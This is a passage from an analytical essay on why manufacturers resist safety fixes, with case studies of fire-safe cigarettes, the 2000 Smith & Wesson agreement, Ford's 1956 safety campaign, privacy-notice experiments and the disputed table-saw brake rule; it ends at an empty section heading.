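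The obvious federal body to require a fire standard for cigarettes was the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which already had fire standards for mattresses, carpets and children's sleepwear. But Congress had barred the commission from dealing with tobacco when it created it in 1972, and again in 1976, as the Alicia Patterson Foundation recounts. A fire standard would have required an exception to that ban, and people would soon have asked why the commission could examine cigarettes for fire risk but not for cancer risk.

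Congressman Joseph Moakley introduced a bill in 1979 that would have given the commission this power, after a cigarette fire in his Massachusetts district killed a couple and their five children. The bill failed, and in 1984 Congress set up a study group instead. The group reported three years later that a cigarette less likely to start fires was technically feasible and might be economically feasible. In 1990 Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, to develop a way of testing cigarettes. Neither the 1984 law nor the 1990 law allowed any agency to regulate cigarettes.

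This history fits the precedent motive well, but the companies' own documents support it less clearly. *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* reports that in the 1980s the tobacco industry warned that a ban on cigarette advertising would be the "thin edge of the wedge", with alcohol, cars, salt and butter next. According to *Hiding in the Shadows*, an account of Philip Morris's use of allies to fight regulation, the industry planned in 1989 to oppose another advertising bill by making "the slippery slope real". The plan sounds more like a way to recruit other industries than a private fear, and both disputes were about advertising rather than product design.

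British American Tobacco, the parent of Brown & Williamson, recorded a different reason in a 1983 document about fire-safe cigarettes. It said the industry's trade group had decided not to work actively on self-extinguishing cigarettes "for product liability reasons". *Time to legislate for fire-safe cigarettes in Australia* quotes the document and concludes that the industry's main worry was lawsuits from people with burns. Companies that privately feared lawsuits would also have wanted to keep federal regulators away, since a fire standard would help show that a safer cigarette was possible. The fight over jurisdiction is therefore weak evidence that they feared precedent for its own sake.

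New York eventually acted alone, passing a law in 2000. From June 2004, cigarettes sold in the state had to pass a test that had evolved from the federal laboratory's work. A technician places a lit cigarette on ten layers of filter paper and watches whether it burns all the way down. A brand passes if no more than 10 of 40 cigarettes do. Congress had paid for research to avoid regulating cigarettes, and that research made it easier for a state to regulate them. This is a good real example of Volokh's point about costs, though the research was supposed to be a harmless substitute for a rule.

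The rule seems to have done little damage. Alpert and colleagues tested five popular brands and found that on average 10% of the New York cigarettes burned to the end, compared with almost all of those from Massachusetts and California. One New York brand exceeded the limit, burning to the end 30% of the time. New York's convenience stores had suggested that sales might fall by 40%, but tax records showed no decline. Prices were no higher in Albany than in Boston. Of 19 toxic compounds in the smoke, 14 were at similar levels in New York and Massachusetts cigarettes, and five were slightly higher in the New York ones.

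These were early results from a study funded by an anti-smoking group. Shops could keep selling their old stock for up to 180 days, and the sales figures stopped in November, so many smokers may still have been buying the old cigarettes. But even later, the rule did not cause the loss of sales that would have mattered most to the companies' argument, because they could still sell their main brands.

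Further rules did follow, but the other states copied the first one, and the same brands remained on sale in all of them. In 2009 Congress also gave the Food and Drug Administration broad power over cigarettes, including the power to set standards for their contents. That law came out of the long fight over smoking and health, and fire safety was almost incidental to it. *Compromise or Capitulation* notes that the law overrode state standards for tobacco products but not those on fire safety.

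By 2005, Philip Morris had publicly supported a national fire-safety law, though not separate state laws. It had also sold one brand with a reduced fire risk, Merit Select, nationwide before the New York rule took effect. A company that feared any federal involvement would have done neither. Philip Morris may have concluded that some rule was coming and that a single national law would be easier to comply with than fifty state laws.

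### Design standards and performance standards

The New York rule is a performance standard, which prescribes only the result a product must achieve. Manufacturers could have tried to pass the test with less dense tobacco, a thinner cigarette or a different paper. A design standard would have required banded paper, and perhaps specified the width of the bands. All five brands that Alpert and colleagues studied used bands anyway, but the companies could switch to something better without asking New York to change its rule.

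When Congress took up car safety in 1965 and 1966, American carmakers at first asked it to rely on voluntary standards that the industry would help write. Congress still passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, but the act defined a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance, which left most decisions about styling and engineering with the companies.

A performance standard works only if its test reflects the danger in real use. The cigarette test uses ten layers of filter paper instead of furniture, so a brand could in principle pass and still set fire to a sofa. The federal laboratory checked and found that cigarettes that did better in the test were also less likely to ignite real upholstered furniture. Design standards are easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to see whether the part is there. A performance standard may also leave firms with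 less choice than it appears to, as saw makers complained when regulators proposed a rule that only patented technology seemed able to meet.

A performance standard should satisfy a firm that mainly wants control of design, but it may alarm one that fears precedent, because it is easy to tighten. New York could make its rule much stricter by changing 25% to 10%, without new research or a new test. A regulator that wants to tighten a design standard usually has to find a better design and show that it works. A firm that opposes a specified part but offers to meet a target is probably worried about control. If it also opposes the target, the likelier explanations are precedent, liability or the cost of compliance.

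### The Smith & Wesson agreement

By early 2000 Smith & Wesson, the largest American gun maker, faced more than 30 lawsuits, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith Wesson Agreement*. Many came from cities that wanted the industry to pay for the consequences of gun violence. The Clinton administration was threatening to support another lawsuit on behalf of 3,200 public housing authorities. Andrew Cuomo, the housing secretary, later recalled that one of his lawyers had called five gun manufacturers to propose talks and none had responded.

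Smith & Wesson did eventually negotiate, and signed an agreement on 17 March 2000. The governments that signed would drop their lawsuits and bring no similar ones. In return, the company promised to change how it designed and sold its guns, as HUD (2000), Cuomo's Department of Housing and Urban Development, announced that day. The text of the agreement, which Law Insider (2000) reproduces, mixes design standards with performance standards:

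| The agreement prescribed a design | The agreement prescribed a result |
|---|---|
| A second, hidden serial number | No more than six malfunctions in 600 rounds |
| A built-in lock within 24 months | Passing a drop test from one metre onto steel |
| A firing-pin block or lock on every pistol | A child under six cannot readily operate the gun |

Some terms combined the two. A barrel had to be at least three inches long unless the gun passed an accuracy test. The company could make a gun hard for a small child to fire by using a heavier trigger, a mechanism too large for a five-year-old's hands, or a sequence of separate actions. The company also had to spend 2% of its revenue from gun sales on smart-gun technology and build that technology into all new designs within three years.

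A five-member commission would oversee the agreement by majority vote. Cities and counties would choose two members, and the states, the federal firearms bureau and the manufacturers would choose one each. Other companies' decisions could also change Smith & Wesson's designs. If other manufacturers accepted stricter terms, Smith & Wesson would have to accept them too, provided that it and those manufacturers together accounted for at least half of US handgun sales.

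Beretta's American company refused to sign any such agreement. In NRA's *Beretta Statement On The S&W Agreement* (2000), its general counsel, Jeff Reh, pointed out that Beretta and almost every other handgun maker already supplied locks with their guns. He objected instead that the agreement "surrenders firearm design and distribution control to antigun politicians", because three of the five commissioners would represent governments that were suing the industry or threatening to.

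Beretta's statement is unusually good evidence for the control motive, because the company had already adopted the best-known fix in the agreement and still refused to sign. However, this was a public statement to gun owners, so Beretta had every reason to give an explanation they would like. The agreement also included many terms that Beretta wasn't already following, including limits on magazines and new duties for dealers.

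Reh somewhat overstated the commission's powers when he said it could ban an advertisement showing a father and son hunting. The agreement did forbid marketing that would particularly appeal to juveniles, but it gave the commission no specific power over advertisements. The commission would review test results, and nothing in the text let it write new design requirements. But the list of its powers was expressly not exhaustive, and somebody would have had to decide what "readily operated" by a small child meant. A manufacturer could reasonably worry about leaving that decision to a commission on which it had one vote in five.

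He also argued that the settlement set a precedent. In his view, activists would list the measures they wanted, call whatever a manufacturer hadn't done "negligence", and sue, and Smith & Wesson had shown by settling that this worked. This concern has little to do with who sits on a commission, and it would have applied even if the settlement had consisted entirely of performance standards.

Smith & Wesson also cited control, but as a reason to sign. Robert Hausman, who covered the reaction in the gun trade, quotes the company as saying that it could let others determine its fate or take part and "exercise some control". A firm that expects no regulation will protect its freedom by refusing to negotiate, but one that expects courts or legislators to impose something worse may keep more of its freedom by making a deal. The two companies may have valued control equally and disagreed only about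 what would happen if they refused.

How much control Smith & Wesson gave up is also disputed. In April 2000 the company published its interpretation of the agreement. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) said this document showed that the deal was a sham that mostly wrote the company's existing practices into a contract. The centre favours gun control, so it had no reason to reassure gun owners that the terms were mild.

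Even if its terms were mild, the agreement was a commercial disaster for the company that signed it. The NRA (2000) condemned it within days as "a futile act of craven self-interest". Retailers and gun owners boycotted the company, and its sales plummeted. Its British owner sold it to an Arizona company in May 2001. Other gun makers could see what had happened, which gave them a reason not to sign even if they cared little about control of design.

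### Whether rules are hard to undo

Manufacturers argue that regulators make mistakes and are slow to correct them. Reh's example was a minimum trigger weight of ten pounds, which would make a gun harder for a small child to fire but also harder for an elderly or infirm owner who needed it for self-defence. A company that made this mistake on its own could lighten the trigger on its next model, but if a rule required the heavy trigger, every manufacturer would have to keep it until the regulator changed the rule.

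Volokh's camera example suggests why a change of mind may come too late. Some voters oppose the cameras only because of the expense, so they have no reason to support taking them down once the government has bought them. Similarly, a manufacturer that has paid to retool for a bad rule has less reason to fight for its repeal, and may even come to like the rule because newcomers must pay to meet it.

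New Jersey's handgun law supports the manufacturers on this point. Legislators passed a bill to replace it, but the New Jersey Legislature's record of *NJ S3249* shows that the bill died in January 2016 when the governor took no action. A replacement became law in July 2019 as the New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S101* (2019). Removing the original mandate took 17 years, although it had never come into force and had probably discouraged the guns it was meant to promote.

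The new law set up a commission to approve smart guns and required dealers to sell them, but let dealers keep selling ordinary handguns. *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, by the gun-control group Giffords, reports that a dealer who doesn't comply faces a fine of up to $500 for a first offence and a six-month licence suspension for a third. Gun owners had feared that the rules would get stricter, but this law was considerably weaker than the one before it.

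The Smith & Wesson agreement was much easier to undo. The Bush administration declined to enforce it, and in 2005 Congress passed a law that protects gun makers from many lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. The company's concession did not lead to tighter federal regulation of gun design. The other manufacturers may still have been right to worry, because their resistance and the boycott may have stopped further rules. The cigarette companies are a better test of that fear because they lost, and the fire-safety rules that followed did them little visible harm.

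The agreement did eventually help people sue Smith & Wesson, even though it stated that nothing in it was an admission of liability. The company never carried out its promise, and the American government never enforced it. In 2018 a man in Toronto shot 15 people, killing two, with a stolen Smith & Wesson pistol that had no smart-gun technology. Victims and their families sued the company, and in 2025, 25 years after it signed the agreement, the Ontario Court of Appeal allowed their negligence claim to go ahead as a class action. According to the NRA, the court treated the agreement as "some minimal evidence" that the technology might have prevented the shooting. The court has not decided whether the company was negligent, and the judge it overruled had thought that a promise could be good public policy without showing that the existing design was careless.

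## The view that firms do not want to remind buyers of danger

A shopper who notices a safety feature may conclude both that the product is safer than its rivals and that products of this kind are dangerous. A firm can't easily convey one idea without the other. The first helps it sell the product, but the second can lose the sale altogether, particularly if the shopper hadn't been thinking about accidents before.

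A firm may have this worry even if nobody is suing it or trying to regulate it. A carmaker with no old cars on the road could still decide against mentioning crashes in the showroom. The worry may also discourage research. Givelber points out that if a cigarette company even investigated whether it could make its product less toxic, smokers might start to doubt the industry's claim that nobody had proved cigarettes caused illness.

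People in industry often say that "safety doesn't sell", as one table-saw executive told Stephen Gass. They may mean that buyers don't care about a safety feature, so the firm can't recover what it spends on it. Or they may mean that the feature frightens buyers away, so sales fall even if the feature costs nothing. Only the second meaning supports the view that firms don't want to remind buyers of danger, because the first is an objection to direct cost.

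### Ford's 1956 safety campaign

In the American car industry, the saying comes largely from Ford's 1956 models. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation, writes that Ford's safety campaign grew out of crash research at the company and at Cornell University. The Cornell researchers had found that people thrown out of a car were more than twice as likely to suffer a significant injury as those who stayed inside. Many drivers believed that being thrown clear would save them.

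Every 1956 Ford had stronger door latches, a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash, and a mirror less likely to shed glass. Buyers could add padding to the dashboard and sun visors for $16, or both padding and seat belts for $25. Ford supplied these options at cost, though installing a pair of belts added another $12.

Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, made safety a main theme of its advertising. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of that for safety. On live television, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt. Dealers received brochures that compared pictures of crashed Fords and Chevrolets. If pictures of wrecks in a showroom put people off buying cars, this campaign should have hurt Ford's sales.

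The options sold well. Ronan quotes a Ford press release that compares them with earlier options in their first year:

| Option | First year | Buyers who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash padding | 1956 | 45% |
| Automatic transmission | 1951 | 25% |
| Seat belts | 1956 | about 14% |
| Tinted glass | 1952 | 6% |
| Power steering | 1953 | 4% |

Ronan gives another count for seat belts, 11.2%. McNamara told Congress that demand had far exceeded the company's expectations. Ford suddenly wanted 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers who had been making about 50 a month for aircraft.

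Even so, Ford soon dropped the theme. Chevrolet overtook Ford in sales in late December 1955, and about a month later Ford's management told its public relations department to play down safety and promote performance and styling. By late summer the advertisements didn't mention safety.

Carmakers concluded that the campaign had failed, as Nash's seat belts had before it. Nash put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) adds that studies by Nash and Ford found large numbers of customers removing their belts. A museum caption, The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, still repeats the saying, along with the claim that selling safety did not increase sales.

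The sales figures don't support the legend that the campaign drove buyers away. Ford's share of new car registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% in 1955 to 28.4% in 1956, while General Motors stayed at 50.8%, even though Ford had hardly restyled its cars and GM had substantially restyled its Chevrolet range. Some Ford officials thought the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than they would otherwise have expected. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from the car-history site Mac's Motor City Garage, also finds little evidence that Ford lost sales to Chevrolet.

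Two surveys were also encouraging, but they are weaker evidence because they left out people whom the campaign had discouraged from buying a Ford. McNamara reported that 14% of people who bought a Ford in 1956 gave safety as their most important reason. At the Chicago Automobile Show, 31% of visitors who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as their major reason.

Market shares do reflect those people, unless they were put off every brand equally. American carmakers built about 15% fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, but 1955 was a record year, so the fall can be explained without supposing that Ford frightened buyers away from the whole industry.

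### Why the largest firm has the most to lose

General Motors worried about this kind of industry-wide harm, according to Ralph Nader, the car-safety campaigner and GM's best-known critic. He wrote that a GM executive called Ford's head of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, and that other GM executives appealed to senior people at Ford who had once worked for GM. The GM executives argued that talk of collisions made people feel worse about driving and so hurt every manufacturer.

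GM had more reason to worry than Ford because it had more customers to lose. Suppose a safety campaign persuades a fraction *w* of rivals' customers to switch, but scares a fraction *q* of the firm's own customers out of buying at all. If every sale is equally profitable and the firm's market share is *s*, the campaign pays when

(1 − *s*) × *w* > *s* × *q*.

To make up for every 1% of its own customers that it scared off, Ford had to win over about 0.4% of its rivals' customers. GM would have needed slightly more than 1%. A firm with 5% of the market, like Liggett when it was considering the XA cigarette, would have needed only about 0.05%. So if firms are afraid of alarming buyers, we would expect the small ones to advertise safety and the market leader to want them to stop.

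This view fits what Nader says about GM, but GM may also have had other motives. Its safety engineer chaired an industry committee that concluded in 1955 that offering seat belts, even as an option, would not be "legally justifiable". John Moore, who directed the Cornell crash project, thought GM refused to accept that outsiders had any legitimate interest in car design, which would make control the motive.

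It is also unclear whether GM's complaints made Ford change course. They came at about the same time as Chevrolet's surge, and a company that is falling behind may change its advertising even if no competitor complains.

### Premier, a cigarette that was hard to advertise

R.J. Reynolds had a harder version of this problem with Premier, its cigarette that heated tobacco without burning it. Ford could admit that cars crash without suggesting that anything was wrong with its existing cars. But the obvious reason to buy Premier was that smoke from burning tobacco makes people ill, and Reynolds made nearly all its money from cigarettes that burned tobacco.

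Like its rivals, Reynolds also told courts that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. In one lawsuit, opposing lawyers asked whether it claimed that any of its brands was a "safe" cigarette. Reynolds replied, in an answer Givelber quotes, that it could not reasonably work out what the phrase meant. While it took this position, Reynolds could hardly tell smokers what Premier was supposed to protect them from.

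When Reynolds began test sales of Premier, its cigarette that heated tobacco, in Arizona and St. Louis in 1988, it advertised it as a cleaner smoke. The advertisements left smokers to guess what "cleaner" meant, although Reynolds published a long scientific monograph that year comparing the chemistry and biological effects of such cigarettes with those of ordinary ones. Reynolds withdrew Premier in early 1989.

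A clearer message might not have saved Premier. Smokers complained about the taste and smell, and the cigarette was hard to light. Reynolds also had a regulatory reason to be vague, since an explicit health claim would have made it easier for the Food and Drug Administration to treat Premier as a drug. The vague advertising is good evidence that Reynolds didn't want to criticise its other brands, but the poor sales are weak evidence of whether a franker campaign would have alarmed smokers. Reynolds still launched Premier, so any fears it had about marketing affected what it said about the cigarette more than whether it sold it.

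### Why silence should not last

Economists have a well-known argument that firms with safer products will soon have to tell buyers so. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, separately developed it in 1981. If buyers know that sellers could prove how good their products are, they should treat silence as a bad sign. The seller with the best product will then disclose its quality to avoid being grouped with the others, and buyers will think even less of the sellers who stay silent.

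Suppose three firms sell products that differ only in safety. Buyers who knew the facts would pay $100 for the safest, $80 for the middle one and $60 for the least safe. They know that one product of each kind is on sale, but not which is which, so if no firm says anything they will pay the average:

| | Safest | Middle | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three are silent | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Only the safest firm speaks | $100 | $70 | $70 |
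| The middle firm speaks as well | $100 | $80 | $60 |

The safest firm gains $20 by disclosing how safe its product is. Buyers then know that a silent firm sells either the middle product or the least safe one, so they will pay only $70 for its product, and the middle firm gains $10 by disclosing too. The least safe firm can stay silent, but buyers will know that its product is the least safe.

Something like this began to happen in 1955. GM had said it would not offer seat belts, but by late autumn, after Ford's campaign had started, it had decided to offer them as an option. According to Ronan, other manufacturers also began giving their safety features more advertising time and space.

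The argument depends on several assumptions that often fail, including that proof costs nothing. If proving a product's safety costs $12 a unit, the safest firm still gains by disclosing it, but the middle firm would spend $12 to gain $10, so it does not disclose. Proof must also be believable. Two-thirds of the 39 brands of seat belt that Consumers Union tested in early 1956 failed to meet minimum standards, and shoppers could not tell which ones by looking.

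Buyers must also notice when a firm says nothing and think about what that means, and they often don't. Before Apple required privacy labels in its app store, only half of apps linked to a privacy policy, according to the lecture notes *Psychology of Privacy*. The apps without one included some of the most popular finance and fitness apps, marketing researcher Aaron Brough says in Today in Digital's *The Uncomfortable Truth About Privacy Consent Banners*. He adds that a missing notice doesn't usually worry people.

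*Privacy and Information Avoidance* (Svirsky, 2022) suggests that some people would rather not know how a choice affects their privacy. Participants in an experiment chose between 50 cents and keeping their Facebook profiles private. When they saw this choice directly, 67% chose privacy. When they had to click to see which option kept their profile private, only 40% ended up with it. The theory predicts that people will click when they lose nothing by it, or else assume the worst. After a privacy scandal at Facebook, the share choosing privacy in the click version rose to 58%, but 40 days later it had fallen to 46%.

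The most important assumption behind the marketing motive is that buyers already know about the hazard. Suppose some buyers have never thought about it and would pay $110 for any of the three products. If the safest firm speaks, these buyers will learn of the danger and pay only $100, so the firm loses $10 on each of them. It gains $20 on each buyer who already knew. Speaking is therefore profitable only if more than a third of buyers know about the hazard. Below that level, all three firms stay silent, because even the safest one, which has the most reason to speak, would earn less by doing so.

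So the fear of alarming buyers should deter firms most when a hazard is unfamiliar. Drivers in 1955 knew that cars crashed, and anyone can see that a table saw might cut off a finger. Carmakers and saw makers had less reason to fear drawing attention to the danger than a firm whose customers hadn't yet thought of it.

### Experiments on reassurance

The best experimental evidence concerns privacy. In *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, Brough, Norton and colleagues (2022) tested whether a formal notice about how a company protects personal data makes people less willing to buy. The title refers to how bulletproof glass protects people but may also make them wonder why they need protection. Most managers the researchers surveyed expected privacy notices to make customers feel more secure.

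They then ran one field experiment and five online experiments with nearly 20,000 people. The field experiment ran for seven days at Borrowell, a Canadian financial technology company with over a million users. People signing up had to complete nine steps and provide information such as their income, birth date and access to a credit report. Borrowell randomly showed each visitor one of two first screens. One had only a link to the privacy policy, while the other also explained the company's commitment to protecting personal information.

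Significantly fewer people enrolled after seeing the explanation. Brough told Today in Digital that if the week was typical, displaying the explanation permanently could cost Borrowell hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. This is stronger evidence than a survey because customers were deciding whether to use a real service.

The online experiments help explain the result. Notices reduced trust and interest in buying even when they emphasised protection or left out any worrying practices, but they didn't change how much people thought the product was worth. The loss of trust and interest disappeared when people already had a reason to distrust the company. This is what we would expect from the three-firm example if those people had the danger in mind before they saw the notice.

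The effect also disappeared when the notice included a phrase such as "We care about protecting your privacy!" In one study, people who saw a notice with a caring phrase were more interested in buying than people who saw no notice. In *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*, an interview by Beck and Sanwal (2023), the researchers say that the caring phrase in one example was six words of a 22-word notice. If six words can reverse the effect, a company that fears alarming its customers can avoid doing so at very little cost.

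However, the remedy may be less reliable than that. One of the caring phrases Brough mentions is "We're committed to the protection of your information," but the explanation that lowered enrolment at Borrowell was also about the company's commitment to protecting information. The exact wording or the length may explain the difference, but a firm could easily choose a phrase it expected to be reassuring and get the opposite result.

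The managers' answers also cast doubt on the marketing motive. If most managers expect a safety message to reassure customers, fear of alarming customers can't be why those managers leave it out. The experiments establish an effect on buyers, but this doesn't show that sellers fear that effect, and in this setting few apparently did.

Nobody seems to have published an exact replication of these experiments, but a few similar ones exist. Marreiros, Tonin and colleagues (*Now that you mention it*, 2016) ran two online experiments in which participants read positive or negative information about how companies treat privacy. Participants became more cautious about disclosing information that could identify them, even when they had read something positive. This supports the idea that merely raising the subject can make people wary.

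*Bolder is Better* (2021) is sometimes relevant to this debate, but it tested how people respond to bad news. About 2,170 people saw a description of an app, and some also saw a notice that disclosed intrusive practices. Their intention to use the app fell by 1.03 points on a six-point scale when the notice listed only those practices, and by 0.58 points when it mixed them with others. People who avoid an app after learning that it is intrusive are responding sensibly, and a firm with a safer product would have no such news to give.

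Other tests found that reassurance helped. NextAfter's *How the presence of a privacy statement affects email acquisition* describes a test on a page that asked visitors for their email addresses. NextAfter, a consultancy, suspected that the page's privacy statement was making people anxious, so it removed the statement for some of the 682 visitors. Among visitors who did not see the statement, 18.1% signed up, compared with 27.1% of those who did. The test was small and the firm sells marketing advice, though the result contradicted its own hunch. People who are asked for an email address may already be thinking about spam, so a promise not to misuse it does not give them a new reason to worry.

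Tone also seems to matter. Terry College of Business' *Do you trust me now?* reports five studies in which people read terms of use with or without short summaries in plain English. The summaries made people more trusting of the company and more willing to share personal information. Since everyone saw the legal terms, these studies don't show whether saying nothing would have worked even better.

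All these experiments are about personal data, and they may be a poor guide to products that can injure people, because a reminder of physical injury is very different from a reminder of a lost password. The closest work on AI, Rodenbeck and Meyer's master's thesis *Personalising with Purpose* (2026), is about disclosures on web pages that generative AI personalises, so it too concerns data more than physical danger.

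### When safety becomes a selling point

Safety is easier to sell when buyers can compare products. In *Capitalizing on Privacy Practices*, the blogger Dissent (2011) relays a summary of a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which people were more likely to buy from online shops that protected their privacy. The availability and accessibility of information about the shops' practices affected their choices. Shoppers who learn about a risk and can see which shop is safer can buy from that shop instead of giving up on the purchase, so the safer shop may not lose a sale by reminding them of the risk.

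When every seller must carry a label, buyers can also see when a seller has disclosed nothing. Apple's app labels show when a developer has not provided details about its privacy practices. Brough and colleagues found that conspicuously missing information of this kind reduced people's interest in an app, just as a formal notice did. Once the labels exist, a firm can no longer avoid the subject by saying nothing, so it may as well try to look good.

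Federal rules had a similar effect on carmakers in the late 1980s, when the rules began to require airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Buyers could no longer avoid being reminded of crashes by choosing another brand. By the 1990 model year, Chrysler was fitting driver's airbags as standard in the cars it built in the United States, and its chairman, Lee Iacocca, was promoting them in advertisements. That July, Henry Cook advised against a better latch for the company's minivans. Few buyers would have noticed the latch, so fear of alarming them was probably not his reason.

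## The view that the reason was cost after all, a poor fix or inattention

Sceptics think that people who look for hidden motives often overlook ordinary explanations. Companies turn down design changes all the time because the change costs too much, might not work, or is proposed to someone who doesn't see why it matters. Outsiders hear about few of these decisions, mostly those that ended in deaths and a lawsuit.

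Suppose a carmaker's engineers propose 1,000 small changes a year, managers reject 500 of them for ordinary reasons, and five of those 500 later turn out to have mattered for safety. A lawyer who examines those five will find a cheap part, an early complaint and a manager who said no. The lawyer would find the same things if the managers had been afraid of juries, so the pattern is not evidence for either explanation.

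### What a saw brake would cost

Supporters of Stephen Gass's table-saw brake usually quote the price of its parts. SawStop put this at about $58 a saw in 2012, and another firm said $74. Both figures appear in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), in which the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed requiring this kind of protection.

The manufacturers' trade group, the Power Tool Institute, prefers to compare retail prices. According to its *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, SawStop's smallest saw starts at $899, while similar saws without the brake sell for $150 to $400. The group says a mandate would add $900 to $1,000 to the price of a bench saw, the light, portable kind that makes up about four-fifths of sales. It also asks why Gass hasn't added the brake for about $55 if he really could.

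Neither the price of the parts nor the shop price measures the direct cost. The parts price leaves out the work of redesigning a light saw so that the blade has room to drop and the frame withstands the jolt. The shop price includes whatever premium SawStop can charge as the only seller. Commission staff estimated that the device would add $193 to $651 to the cost of making each bench saw, before royalties, and that the cheapest saws would more than double in price, to $400 or more.

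The trade group puts the median price of a bench saw at about $250, so even the commission's lowest estimate is more than three-quarters of the price. The fix was therefore not cheap for most of the saws the industry sold, although it is the most famous example of a cheap fix that an industry refused.

Whether the brake was cheap beside the harm it would prevent depends on whose figures one uses:

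| | Power Tool Institute | CPSC |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the price of a bench saw | $900–$1,000 | $285–$700 |
| How often the brake fires | More than once a year | About once in nine years |
| New cartridge | $95–$130 | $95 |
| New blade | $60–$80 | $30–$90 |
| Royalty | 8% of the retail price | Left out |
| Injuries, per year | At least 50% below CPSC's figure | $3.97 billion |
| Net effect of a mandate, per year | −$388 million | +$1.28 to +$2.32 billion |

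The commission left out royalties because they transfer money from one company to another without using up resources. For a toolmaker they are still a direct cost, though an 8% royalty on a $250 saw is only $20.

The two sides disagree most sharply about false alarms. The trade group says that damp wood, static electricity and voltage spikes can set off the brake, which destroys the blade. The commission's figure of once in nine years came from SawStop, which stood to benefit from a low figure. But the trade group hasn't been consistent. In 2017 it told the commission that replacement parts would cost about $36 a year, which is hard to reconcile with more than one activation a year at $155 or more each.

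Even frequent false alarms would not reverse the commission's conclusion on their own. One activation a year at $210 would cost about $1,800 over a bench saw's ten-year life, discounted at 3%. Adding the commission's highest estimate of all the other costs brings the total to about $2,900, still slightly less than the $3,150 in injury costs that the device should prevent.

That last number is easier to dispute. The commission counted 49,176 medically treated blade injuries a year and valued them at about $80,650 each. Pain and suffering, which it estimated from jury awards, made up 69% of the total. If only medical bills and lost work are counted, the benefit falls to about $980 per bench saw, between the commission's low ($338) and high ($1,210) estimates of the cost. The published total is also somewhat too high, because the commission assumed that the device would prevent 90% of the harm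 but added up the benefits as if it prevented all of it. Correcting this gives a net benefit of about $1.1 to $2.1 billion a year.

The trade group's injury count is much less believable. Its members received 25 reports of blade injuries on bench saws in six years, and from these it calculates that all the bench saws in the country would have caused 74. Emergency departments treated about 2,800 table-saw amputations in 2017 alone. Few people who go to hospital after losing a finger also report it to the manufacturer.

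Cost alone can explain why a company would reject a fix that is worth having for society. Buyers and their insurers pay for most injuries, while the toolmaker pays for the brake. The commission expected a mandate to cut sales of table saws by 17% to 50%, and a company that was the only one to adopt the brake would do worse, because its customers could buy a rival's saw for $250.

Cost is a much weaker explanation for the lack of a brake on expensive saws. Cabinet saws, heavy saws found in serious workshops, sell for about $1,400 to $5,000. The brake would add $321 to $1,002 to the cost of making one and prevent more than $11,000 in injury costs over the saw's life. If cost had been the only obstacle, the large manufacturers should have offered the brake on these saws first.

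### How patents turned a mandate into a gift

The Power Tool Institute counts about 75 active American patents on Gass's technology. In 2015 Bosch announced the Reaxx, a bench saw that used a small explosive charge to pull the blade below the table without damaging the blade. SawStop complained to the International Trade Commission, which in January 2017 barred Bosch from importing the saw because it infringed two of SawStop's patents.

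Bosch's Reaxx saw is good evidence for the sceptics. Someone at Bosch had called the brake a liability concern thirteen years earlier, yet the company eventually built its own version and tried to sell it. The saw left the American market because of patent law.

Gass and his partners had asked the safety commission in April 2003 to require such protection on every table saw. A rule would have greatly strengthened their bargaining position. Without one, a toolmaker would pay no more for a licence than the brake added to its profits, but under a rule it would pay up to its entire profit on table saws, since the alternative was to stop selling them. The commission had no power to grant licences or limit their price.

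The commission wrote its proposed rule as a performance standard, under which a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into an artificial finger moving towards the blade at one metre per second. The trade group replied that if nobody could pass without SawStop's patents, the rule was in effect a design standard. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, warned in its *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that most if not all small manufacturers would leave the market.

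The commission accepted that a single supplier dominated the technology, and it proposed to give manufacturers three years to find alternatives. It pointed to a system from Felder, an equipment maker, that repels the blade with magnets, but Felder sold it only on a saw costing more than $25,000. SawStop sued Felder over patents in May 2024. SawStop offered to open one important patent to everyone if the rule passed, but the offer did not cover its other patents.

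It was also unclear whether SawStop would license the rest of its patents on reasonable terms. A German company, TTS Tooltechnic Systems, had bought the business in 2017. Its chief executive told the commission in 2019 that deciding what a licence should include was no longer simple. ToolGuyd, a trade blog, guessed in 2023 that the commission was waiting for enough patents to expire before it acted.

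Instead, the commission announced on 20 August 2025 that it was dropping the table-saw rule and several others (CPSC, *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings*, 2025). The acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said the proposal had risked creating "a government-sanctioned monopoly" (*Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman*). Consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty" and predicted more amputations (ConsumerAffairs, *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*).

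The withdrawal became formal on 29 September 2025, and any new attempt must start with a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). The commission has had a quorum again since 8 September 2026 (CPSC, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze*, 2026), so it could issue one. But a revival seems unlikely while Feldman remains acting chairman.

Patents are a good reason to oppose a mandate, and they help explain why the manufacturers fought one for two decades. They explain less about 2002, when no mandate was pending and Ryobi had already signed a licence agreement. For those early years, inattention may be a better alternative to fear of liability than patents are. Table saws probably bring in less than 1% of revenue at each of five large manufacturers, which makes it easier to believe the Ryobi lawyer who said the company had lost interest.

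### Fixes that users defeat

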